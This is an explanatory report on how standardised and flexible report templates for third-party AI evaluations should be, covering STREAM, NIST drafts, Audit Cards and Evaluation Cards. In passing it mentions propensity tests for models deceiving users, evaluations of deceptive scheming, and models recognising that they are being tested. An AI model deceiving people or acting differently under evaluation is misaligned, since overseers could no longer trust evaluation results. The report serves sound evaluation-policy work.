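# Standard report templates for third-party AI evaluators and how flexible they should be

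## Third-party AI evaluations and the question of report templates

A third-party AI evaluation is a test or audit of an AI system by an organisation that neither develops nor deploys it. Government institutes, nonprofits, university groups and commercial testing firms all carry out such evaluations. Most of them write a report at the end, but there is no generally accepted format for it. One evaluator publishes a table of scores with a paragraph on method, while another writes a long account of how its staff got past a chatbot's safeguards. Readers will struggle to compare two such reports, and will find it even harder to notice what either one left out.

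A report template sets which items a report must contain, and sometimes their order, wording or format. But evaluators do very different kinds of work. The number of test questions, for example, is very important in a report on exam-style testing but irrelevant to an audit of a company's safety procedures. The more a template specifies, the more often evaluators will face requirements that don't apply to their work.

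### Who reads the reports

The developers of the tested systems usually read evaluation reports most closely, and they often arranged the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims about safety-critical capabilities and protections, add methodological independence, and supplement the company's own expertise. A developer needs specifics to get these benefits. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute notes that developers may require detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to fix the problems.

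Regulators and other officials want to judge risks and decide what oversight a system needs, but many of them are not specialists. Some also have legal criteria to apply. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is not caused by a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. A score alone does not give officials enough information to check whether an evaluation meets these requirements.

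Buyers also use evaluation reports. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft testing guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment in January 2026, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of these reports. They mainly want to know whether the test resembles the job they have in mind. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model that may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on the same model may invent a refund policy. The chatbot's buyer can learn very little from a high place on a public leaderboard about whether it will describe refunds correctly.

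Other evaluators read reports to repeat the work or build on it, so they need routine technical details. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI institutes), recommends recording the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, and the settings for running and scoring. The serving company matters because different providers can offer nominally the same model with materially different capabilities.

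No single page will satisfy all these readers. A minister wants a paragraph, but an engineer wants the transcripts, and some of what the engineer wants would be dangerous to publish. Anyone designing a template has to decide which reader it is for, or how to serve several at once.

### Kinds of evaluation

Six kinds of evaluation come up repeatedly in the debate. The definitions below follow the Network where it has one.

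- An automated benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that a model answers and software scores, often with a second language model as the grader. The questions may be multiple-choice or open-ended. For open-ended ones the grader typically works from a rubric, a written scale of what a response must contain to reach each level.
- An agent evaluation tests whether a model can use tools, over many steps and with feedback along the way, to solve a complex problem. NIST gives debugging software and uncovering security vulnerabilities as examples.
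- Safeguard testing, or red-teaming, is adversarial. The testers probe a system for weaknesses, for instance by trying to talk it out of its refusals.
- A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving a user, as distinct from whether it is able to.
- A human uplift study measures whether people carry out a task better with an AI system than they would otherwise, for example with only an internet search.
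- A company-level audit examines the developer instead of a model. The auditor might check whether the company follows its own safety policy, or how well it protects its models from theft.

Benchmarks, red-teaming and agent evaluations partly overlap. Evaluators can automate some red-teaming, such as checks on whether a model refuses a list of harmful requests, and the result then looks much like a benchmark. An agent evaluation can also have a fixed task list and an automatic score. A template for benchmarks must therefore state which evaluations count as benchmarks, which is hard to draft.

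### Templates, checklists, schemas and methods standards

Checklists, templates and schemas all shape a report, though people don't always use these terms consistently. A reporting checklist lists what a report should cover and leaves the form to the author, so two evaluators can satisfy the same checklist with very different reports. A template can also set the order of the items, the headings, or the exact wording. A schema defines each field and its permitted values precisely enough for a computer to read the report. For example, the "Model settings" section of a template might become several fields in a schema, including one for temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) that accepts a number but not the word "default".

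A methods standard covers the test rather than the report. NIST's January draft, AI 800-2, is mostly a methods standard, covering how to choose, run and analyse automated benchmarks. In August 2026, NIST released a much broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which sets out a structured approach to assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. It starts from the observation that requirements and evaluation methods can vary significantly between applications.

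Evaluation methods and reporting overlap. AI 800-2 ends with a section on reporting results. A reporting rule can also change how evaluators test. For example, evaluators who must state a margin of error have to run a test that lets them compute one.

### Four things a template can fix or leave free

A template can be flexible in several ways, and two people who disagree about one of these may agree about the rest. The item "accuracy", the share of test questions a model gets right, is enough to show how these kinds of flexibility differ.

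A template may require an accuracy score or leave it optional. A benchmark report would be strange without one, but red-teaming doesn't involve counting right answers, so evaluators would either leave a required accuracy field blank or make up a number.

Two evaluators could each write "accuracy: 83%" under the same heading and be making different claims. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a particular fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. If the claim is about similar questions in general, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87 looks better, but the two intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to think it is better.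 A template that fixed the heading without defining it would leave readers unable to tell which kind of accuracy an evaluator meant.

Wording matters much more for an item like "limitations" than for accuracy, which is a number. A set phrase for limitations is easy to find and compare, but it encourages boilerplate that meets the requirement without giving any information about the specific case. Free prose is less prone to boilerplate but harder to find and compare.

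The last element is how the test is conducted: the prompts, the number of attempts, and the tools the model may use. A template need not specify any of this. Two evaluators can fill in the same form, using the same definitions, even if one gave the model one attempt at each question and the other gave it ten. A methods standard is needed to fix how tests are conducted, and the Network wants even that standard to fix only part of it. Scoring would always be held constant, while prompts could vary with the purpose of the test.

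These choices are largely independent. A template could require certain items with agreed meanings without prescribing how evaluators test or how they write their reports. One that prescribed layout and phrasing but left its terms undefined would look more standardised but be less useful.

### How the question arose

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are the European Union and nine countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. They met in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed its current name. The UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

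In February 2026 the Network published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which sets out what its members had and had not agreed on and is hosted by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Members agreed that evaluators should communicate their methods, choices and justifications well enough for others to replicate the results, and that report templates are "an effective method of supporting this principle". They also agreed on several points that already form a fair outline of a template: evaluators should refer to their objectives in their reports, describe each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty, and make the main findings comprehensible to non-specialists.

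Support for templates is more qualified later in the same post, under the open questions from discussions between members and the AI industry. Templates for third-party evaluators "could be useful", but attendees did not reach consensus on how flexible they should be, given the wide range of evaluations that may be required. The Network did not record who took which side, or whether they disagreed about items, meanings, wording or something else.

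Some third-party evaluators work from a risk model, a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real-world harm. In a neighbouring entry on the list, attendees observed that other evaluations, such as runs of public benchmarks, do not always measure risk. A compulsory "risk model" section would suit evaluators who have a risk model, but someone who had run a public mathematics test would have to leave it empty or make one up.

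### What the Network has published since

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, the guide to automated evaluation mentioned above. The guide is for third-party evaluators and covers only automated evaluations of models, mostly of capability, that use existing tests. It excludes red-teaming, agent evaluations, propensity evaluations, human uplift studies, assessments by subject experts and the newer "open-world" evaluations, as well as building new tests and interpreting results. Company-level audits are neither covered nor listed among the exclusions. The Network started with automated evaluations because they will probably be among the first that a new evaluator runs. It also noted that many of the practices carry over to agents.

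The Network's guide has no section on reports or templates. It builds on NIST's AI 800-2, whose three parts cover choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide's main sections correspond only to the first two parts.

The guide can still help someone drafting a template. It names many things throughout for evaluators to write down, including every change they made to the prompts and its effect, whether the model's safeguards were on, which settings they tried and discarded, and how they divided the questions between tuning and final testing. The Network asks evaluators to report a few items alongside the results, including statistical uncertainty and any sign in the model's output that it recognised it was being tested. For most items it asks only for documentation, and how much of that belongs in a published report remains unsettled.

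Individual members addressed the other open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which announced the guide on 23 July, lists posts by Singapore's institute on testing whole systems, Canada's on what to disclose, and France's on what to prioritize when resources are short. The Canadian post also mentions a contribution from the EU AI Office's safety unit, apparently on the risks an evaluation should address. Of the five questions from February, only the one about templates seems to have no post of its own.

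The Canadian institute came closest to answering the question. It expects evaluators to use templates increasingly, and links to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). It wrote that such templates are useful but must stay flexible enough to cover every issue its post raises. Greater alignment can improve comparability, while overly rigid approaches "risk encouraging gaming or limiting innovation".

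ISED offers little support for this position. Its post gives no example of a template that encouraged gaming and doesn't specify which part of a template should be flexible. But the institute is less permissive than that one sentence suggests. It proposes that every evaluator, whether a developer, a government agency or an outsider, report at least the intent of the measurement and the contexts it applies to, the methodology, the specification of the model or system, the caveats and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators would have to cover these items but could word them freely. The institute adds that expectations should be proportionate to the system's risk, and that evaluators may withhold dangerous details. Singapore AISI wants something similar for tests of whole systems, whose results depend so much on context that they are difficult to compare across deployments.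 It calls for shared reporting standards that allow comparison "without oversimplifying context", which describes the problem fairly but leaves open how to solve it.

After Seoul, the Network said it would work on further best practices, especially for agents. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published anything more on templates.

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine countries, some of them members of the Network, and the heads of nine AI companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the next day. The signatories include Canada, France, Japan, the UK, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI; the United States is not listed. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format to ensure comparability", and to create a public repository. They suggested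 that the repository could include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results, roughly the same variety that had kept the San Diego attendees from agreeing. They also recognised a role for the Network in making methods and results more comparable. The declaration does not define the format, and the commitment covers only the signatories' own evaluations, so independent evaluators that did not sign do not have to use it.

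## Templates for one kind of evaluation

The variety of evaluations is much less of a problem for a template that covers only one kind. If every report describes a set of questions and a score, the template can have fields for how many questions there were and who wrote the answer key, and nobody has to leave them blank. But evaluators who do other work need a different template or have to adapt this one.

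### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed standard of this type. STREAM stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. A model report, also called a system card, is the document a developer publishes about a new model, often with results from several safety tests. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological (ChemBio) capabilities, such as whether a model can find the mistake in a virology procedure. The authors chose this area partly because there seems to be more agreement there than in many other fields about which AI capabilities would be dangerous.

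The three lead authors each drafted a version, building on an earlier checklist by their co-author Luca Righetti, and then merged the drafts. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies gave feedback. Five people also used a near-final version to score two published model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. One goal was that developers could meet the standard only by being informative. For example, the authors asked what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed, because one vague sentence could satisfy that.

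STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat the test is about; the scores that would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of questions; the origin of the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and how consistently |
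| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and other means of getting the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores for comparison and how the evaluators got them, or a reason for having none and some other point of comparison |
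| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions about risk; evidence that would have changed them; forecasts; time for review before release; disagreements |

Even a template for benchmarks on a single subject needed optional parts, so no single test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three of the grading criteria apply only if people graded the answers and three only if an AI model did, so none of the six apply to a multiple-choice test. Of the five baseline criteria, three apply to tests with human scores to compare against and two to tests without them. A multiple-choice test without a human baseline therefore has 19 criteria to meet, and an AI-graded test with a human baseline has 23.

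Each criterion has a minimum and a further "full credit" part. A report gets half a point for meeting the whole minimum, one point if it also includes all or most of the full-credit part, and nothing if it misses the minimum. Reviewers score every test separately, except on interpretation, where they give one set of scores for all the ChemBio tests in the report. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer using a published benchmark can't rely on readers to look up the human scores in the original paper.

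McCaslin and colleagues think a report doesn't allow independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. They give half points only to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith. But a perfect score wouldn't mean that the model is safe or that the test was good, because a developer could run a badly flawed test, describe the flaws in full and get every point.

### One criterion in detail

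The second criterion under threat relevance concerns what a score would show. To meet the minimum, the developer must state whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has a dangerous capability, or that it lacks one. The developer can also state that the test plays no part in its risk assessment. For full credit, it must give the scores that would count as evidence, justify them briefly, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test.

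Each criterion comes with a "gold standard" example, a passage from an imaginary report. The one for this criterion describes a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The imaginary evaluators had told an outside party in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. Novices, who were science and engineering undergraduates, scored 60%. Picking the right answer from a list is also probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that did worse than the novices would be very unlikely to manage the harder task.

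The evaluators would treat a score above 60% as only minor evidence of danger and would test further. They also admit that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow group of techniques that most misuse wouldn't involve.

If a developer had published only the score, say 58%, it would get no points on this criterion, and readers could not know that 58% and 62% lead to different decisions. If it had added that a low score would be strong evidence against the capability, it would get half a point. The full point requires the threshold, the reason for it and the timing.

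STREAM can be this precise because its scope is narrow. Every test it covers is about a dangerous capability, so it always makes sense to ask what would rule the danger out. That question makes much less sense for a test of how well a model translates contracts.

### The three-page template

The paper also turns the criteria into a three-page template, made up mostly of sentences with gaps. The developer fills in the first part once and the second part for each test. The first part covers the threats the developer considered, the model versions it tested, its usual methods of elicitation (getting a model's best or most realistic performance) and its overall conclusions. Some sentences offer a choice, such as whether the tested version "was / was not" identical to the one released, and grey highlighting marks passages that only some reports need.

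STREAM provides the template for convenience, and evaluators can change it as they like or use their own structure. STREAM is therefore strict about which items a report contains and what they mean, but quite flexible about order and phrasing. This is one possible answer to the question the Network left open in February 2026, though only for one type of test.

### What three developers left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to score the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had also worked on STREAM. The developers had published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores reflect what developers reported unprompted, not the standard's effect. The scores probably also overstate how well the industry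 reports, because Reed and colleagues picked reports that were among the most detailed of the time, and some other companies had published too little to score.

For most tests, two of the three authors independently checked the report against each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote in a few cases. Only one author made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, because of time constraints. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

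A report combining the best reporting on each criterion from the three documents would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full. (The total is 23 rather than 28 probably because the alternatives for grading and baselines were merged.) The reporting on individual tests was much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

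The developers also reported the same benchmark differently. All three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two reported.

Some of these omissions change what a reader would conclude. In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and it was clearly somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts to the same chart. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. This comparison is far more informative about risk than one with earlier models, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

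The o3 report has a different problem. It doesn't explain how the choice of test version could affect the result. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. Readers would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version, where the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have been unable to show the difference. This wasn't concealment, because OpenAI disclosed which version it had used, and SecureBio didn't publish its recommendation to use the harder one until after the o3 report came out.

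Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. The authors single out three of them:

- Sample questions. Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something.
- Full details of elicitation, including the prompts, the tools and the limits on computing time.
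- The results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion about risk.

Developers may have had reasons for these omissions. A sample question can reveal something dangerous or end up in the training data of later models. Elicitation methods could help attackers, and some are commercially valuable. Developers may also prefer to judge all the evidence together rather than commit to a formula. Reed and colleagues think developers can manage these obstacles by redacting parts of a single question, showing the full elicitation details to an outside body, and publishing indicative, non-binding thresholds.

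A template would help much more with some gaps than with others. Developers can often copy the number of questions or the human scores from the benchmark's original paper, so a reminder may be all they need. They are less likely to publish their elicitation methods just because a form has a space for them.

The scoring also shows the limits of precise wording. McCaslin and colleagues wanted independent reviewers to reach similar conclusions in most cases, but three people who had helped write the standard still found that applying it "unavoidably required some subjective judgement". The paper doesn't report how often the two initial reviewers agreed, although STREAM asks developers for that figure when people grade a test. Reviewers who hadn't worked on the standard might well disagree more.

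### NIST AI 800-2

NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers a method of evaluation rather than a subject, so its advice applies whether a benchmark tests biology, coding or customer service. It is for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, explicitly including third-party evaluators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST responsible for the draft and for the report template that the Canadian institute links to. It expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

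The last three of the draft's nine recommended practices cover analysis and reporting. Researchers at Princeton University reviewed them in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Under the first of the three, evaluators should estimate the statistical uncertainty in a score, both from variation in a model's answers to the same question and from the choice of questions. They should also bear in mind that the format of the prompts or the test environment can shift results in ways the statistics don't capture.

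The next practice is to share details and data. NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as the totals. It also lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model did, as an emerging practice. The final practice is to qualify claims about the results.

NIST's advice applies to many more tests than STREAM does, but readers will find it harder to check whether an evaluator followed it. A reader using STREAM can deduct half a point for a missing confidence interval. If an evaluator only has to "consider" publishing results for each question, no reader can tell from the report whether it considered it. NIST's wording is softer partly because its advice covers more kinds of tests, and publishing every question and answer may be harmless for a coding test but reckless for a test about pathogens.

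### Comments on the draft

The comment period for AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. NIST said CAISI did not plan to publish the responses, so most of the public ones are those that respondents posted themselves.

The Princeton researchers welcomed the draft but argued that accuracy is only a small part of what a report should cover. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Two agents can both succeed 70% of the time, but one might fail on the same tasks in every run, which its users can work around, while the other fails on different tasks each time, so nobody can predict when it will go wrong.

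They therefore want reports to include how much results vary between runs of each task, how rewording the instructions affects results, and how severe the failures are. They also want evaluators to qualify their claims by how people will use the system, because an agent with 90% accuracy may be fine as an assistant whose work someone checks but inadequate on its own. Their best evidence supports publishing transcripts. On a customer-service benchmark, the transcripts showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

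This is a good argument for reporting more than accuracy, at least for agents. But some of these items would require evaluators to run more tests, since measuring variation between runs takes more than one run. A small evaluator might reasonably prefer one run of 500 questions to five runs of 100.

Other commenters wanted to widen the draft. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) discusses the growing use of test results in certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. The group asked NIST to address evaluations done for certification and to acknowledge that many people who rely on the results aren't technical. A coalition of civil rights and civil society organisations, in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), praised the draft and hoped to "strengthen and expand" it. Each addition may be sensible, but accepting them all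 would remove much of the simplicity that the draft gets from its narrow scope.

NIST does not appear to have finished the document by July 2026. The Network's guide from that month still links to the initial draft.

### Adapting a narrow template

If a developer hires an outside firm to test whether a model can break into computer networks, the firm might want to use STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues expect extending the standard to cybersecurity to be relatively straightforward. The firm would describe hackers and their targets instead of pathogens, and could keep most of the criteria on grading, uncertainty and baselines. STREAM also has some provisions for agents, which cover details such as the number of subtasks, the definition of success, and the tools and environment available to the model.

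The firm's position as an outsider causes more trouble. It can't know how many days the developer's safety team had to consider the results before release, or when the developer's next model might cross a risk threshold. It may not even know how the version it tested differs from the one released to the public. STREAM recommends that hired evaluators fill in the parts they know best, such as test construction, and leave the rest to the developer. That works when the results appear in the developer's report. If the firm publishes separately, it will lose points for information it never had, because STREAM counts only what is in the document.

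A version for third parties would have to make such items optional or assign them to the developer, and add items about the evaluator. STREAM covers the affiliations of the people who wrote and graded the test, but has no general item on who paid for the evaluation, how much access the evaluator had, or whether the developer could veto publication. The Canadian institute wants every evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest, and the separate Audit Cards proposal covers more of the circumstances of an evaluation.

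Adapting STREAM to a different evaluation method is harder still. STREAM says it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or human uplift studies, and that some of its criteria may be unnecessary there. For uplift studies it offers only a preliminary list of extra items to report, based on interviews with people who have run such studies. The list includes how the evaluators recruited participants, what training in AI tools they gave them, and what they did to stop the comparison group from using AI.

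The interpretation criteria would transfer best to other kinds of evaluation. A red-teamer or a company auditor can state a conclusion, say what evidence would have changed it, and describe any disagreements in the team. These are also some of the items that benchmark reports handled badly. The fields that developers fill in most easily, such as the number of questions, often mean nothing outside a benchmark.

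Anyone combining these documents would also have to reconcile their vocabulary. STREAM and the Network use "elicitation" for what AI 800-2 calls "performance optimization", but they don't use the word in quite the same way. Developers following STREAM describe how they tried to bring out the full range of a model's abilities, whereas the Network also uses the word for tests of typical performance. One evaluator could therefore use an "elicitation" field to describe a month of work to find the model's limits, while another used it to describe an attempt to imitate an ordinary user.

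NIST has tried a more systematic way of extending templates in a neighbouring area. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) drafts templates for describing datasets and models, with "profiles" that extend the templates and their requirements. It keeps the requirements few and clearly separate from recommendations. An organisation must meet every requirement marked "shall" before it can claim to follow the document, and recommendations are marked "should". STREAM could similarly have a general template for benchmarks and a profile for each risk. But the NIST document leaves out whole AI systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. The same objection applies to a profile for human uplift studies, for which STREAM found no existing reporting standard in AI.

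## Templates for all kinds of evaluation

Some researchers have tried to design one format for every kind of evaluation, instead of extending a benchmark template to one kind after another. Such a format can only require details that all evaluations share, such as who did the work, which system they evaluated, why, and how much time and access they had. Methods vary too much for a general format to require the same details about each, so designers have to decide where to put that information. The main proposals differ mostly on this point.

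### Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form for reporting the context of an evaluation. It argues that even a technically sound test can mislead people if the evaluator reports it selectively, and that companies have strong incentives to influence how auditors report on their products.

To decide what the form should cover, they reviewed papers on AI auditing and evaluation. Their first search produced only eight relevant papers, so they widened it to related subjects such as transparency, which brought the total to 25. They scored how strongly each paper recommended reporting each of 24 items, such as the auditors' level of access or the structure of their contract. They then grouped the items under three principles and six features.

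The principles apply to the whole report. Auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions (for example, about how a test relates to outcomes in the real world) and acknowledge the limitations of their work. The features are more specific:

- Who the auditors are, including their expertise and track record. They can give this as a summary for the whole team to protect individuals' privacy.
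- What they evaluated: the version and parts of the system, the threats they had in mind, whether they will repeat the evaluation, and which changes would make the findings obsolete.
- How they evaluated it, and how readers should interpret the scores.
- Their access and resources. Could they see inside the model or only its answers? Were its safeguards switched on? How much time, money and computing power did they have?
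- The integrity of the process: how the auditors came to be chosen, who paid them, and whether a contract limited what they could disclose.
- Review and communication, which covers independent checks on the work, a way to report errors, definitions of key terms and a summary for non-specialists.

The format gives up the most detail in its "how" feature. The right items depend on the type of evaluation, so Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to other literature, such as an existing set of 46 best practices for benchmarks. Their checklist has general questions about the evaluation's design but nothing specific on the number of test questions or the grading.

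An audit card might not have helped much with the virology test in OpenAI's o3 report. The test's format seems to have hidden an improvement over the previous model, and the card's checklist has no specific item for question format. An auditor who already understood the problem could mention it under limitations, but the checklist wouldn't prompt other auditors to look for it.

Staufer and colleagues call the checklist "a flexible guide rather than a rigid requirement". The most important questions come first in each part, and auditors can skip questions that don't apply. The checklist also includes notes on what matters most in different kinds of evaluation, but these add no new items. Access matters particularly in red-teaming, because testers who can examine a model's internals may find very different things from testers who can only chat with it. Propensity evaluations often test a stand-in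 for the behaviour they are meant to measure, so auditors need to justify the link between the two.

The format still doesn't cover everything. Staufer and colleagues define an audit as a formal evaluation of a model or system, not of a company's governance. Many of their questions, especially those about payment and access, would also make sense in a company-level audit. But an auditor checking whether a company follows its own safety policy would have little use for a question about prompting methods.

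### What 20 reports disclosed

Staufer and colleagues also used the format to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. For each component, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

| Component | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What they evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
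| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 0.15 |

Evaluators usually described the test and its weaknesses, at least briefly, but wrote much less about themselves. Only seven reports mentioned access or resources, and all seven scored 1. Twelve gave some details of the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background. None stated what would make the findings obsolete, although developers can update a model within weeks of a test.

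The average integrity score is low, but it still overstates how well the reports did. Only three reports got a point, all of them from developers: Cohere's paper on its Aya model and two of Google's papers on Gemini. Even these mostly described the terms for the people who supplied human comparison scores, not for the evaluators. Seven reports in the sample came from outside evaluators: the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research (which had tested models for deceptive scheming) and the British and American government institutes. None of them got a point for integrity, so readers could not learn how the evaluator had been selected or what its contract allowed it to publish.

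The seven outside reports scored somewhat higher overall than the 13 from developers, averaging about 0.97 across all nine components compared with about 0.80. I would not put much weight on this difference, because the sample is small and the researchers chose reports that focus on advanced systems.

The scores measure disclosure, not quality. An evaluator who wrote that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for review. A three-point scale also hides large differences between reports. The sample mixes outside evaluations with developers' reports on their own models, for which questions about choosing and paying the auditors make less sense. Disclosure may have improved since the survey ended in early 2025.

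Evaluators may leave these things out partly because few people require them. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents that Staufer and colleagues checked, only eight required or recommended reporting on integrity and only two on access. The items that evaluators reported least were also those that rule-makers requested least, although this doesn't prove that a requirement would change what evaluators write.

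### What evaluators and officials said

The researchers interviewed ten people from companies, nonprofits and government, but left two out of the analysis because those conversations were off the record. Several of the remaining eight said that people judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and earlier work. One, who develops evaluations at a large AI company, said reports contain so little about the evaluators because authors run out of time or believe the technical details are enough to show that the work is good.

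Interviewees repeatedly described a conflict between careful testing and companies' wish to release models quickly, and four of them thought evaluators would welcome guidance on timeframes. Until such guidance exists, Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to report how long they had. Readers could then tell a weekend's work from a month's, which they can't do from a score alone.

Interviewees said that other evaluators use the reports more than policymakers do. Officials are short of time and technical knowledge, so they tend to read for the main points. Four interviewees wanted the features ranked for each group of readers, which the researchers left for future work. Longer forms also leave evaluators less time for testing, which Staufer and colleagues acknowledge could be hard on small organisations.

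### Evaluation Cards

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that evaluators haven't widely adopted documentation templates, partly because filling them in repeats work already done for other documents. Their alternative is a website that assembles a record of each result from information already in public databases. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers.

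To design the record, they searched systematically for papers from 2020 to 2025 on evaluation practice. They found 748, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations, which they sorted into five stages: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance, and reporting. They also interviewed ten or twelve technical and policy specialists (the paper gives both numbers), partly to find out which items the specialists would need before using a result and which were merely nice to have.

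The website covers only part of this framework. Its 28 fields are for information that evaluators are likely to publish, such as a benchmark's goal, scoring rule and known limitations. Ghosh and colleagues left out decisions made during an evaluation, such as pilot runs or mid-test changes, because software can't extract unpublished information. Evaluators don't have to complete every field, and the site doesn't give grades.

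Most of the information comes from two sources. A tool called Auto-BenchmarkCards gathers papers and catalogue entries about a benchmark, uses a language model to write a structured description, and checks the description's facts against that material. A shared database called Every Eval Ever holds the results, the settings, and the name of whoever reported each result. The software then matches the different names that sources use for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

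The website also records what each score measures and who reported it. A report might state that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The website lists that number as the accuracy on one group of advanced questions in the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Readers can therefore check whether two "MATH" scores refer to the same questions.

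### Four signals and two views

From these records the software computes four signals, each of which answers a question that came up in the interviews.

The software checks reproducibility, meaning whether someone could run the test again, by looking for the temperature and the maximum answer length, plus a few more settings for agents. This is a very low bar, because a record could pass without the exact prompts. Completeness is the share of the 28 fields that are filled in.

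Provenance shows whether the developer, an outsider or both together reported the score, and lists the benchmark's known risks. The comparability signal flags scores for the same model that differ by more than 5% between setups or organisations, and lists the settings that differ. The threshold is the same for every test and doesn't account for random variation, so score differences on a small benchmark could exceed it by chance.

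Readers can switch between two views of the same record. The research view shows the scoring details and which settings are missing. The summary view appears by default and is meant mainly for officials and other non-specialists. It has short notes on what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. If the prompt template is missing, the summary view says "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

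This is a sensible way to serve several readers. Both views draw on the same record, whereas a written report needs a separate summary for each audience, and those summaries can become inconsistent with the technical text. One interviewee said the site saved a huge amount of time, but Ghosh and colleagues haven't yet tested systematically whether it helps officials understand results better.

### Gaps in the public record

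In June 2026 the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and specific measure lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The two extra fields for agents, on the plan and limits of the evaluation, were empty in every case.

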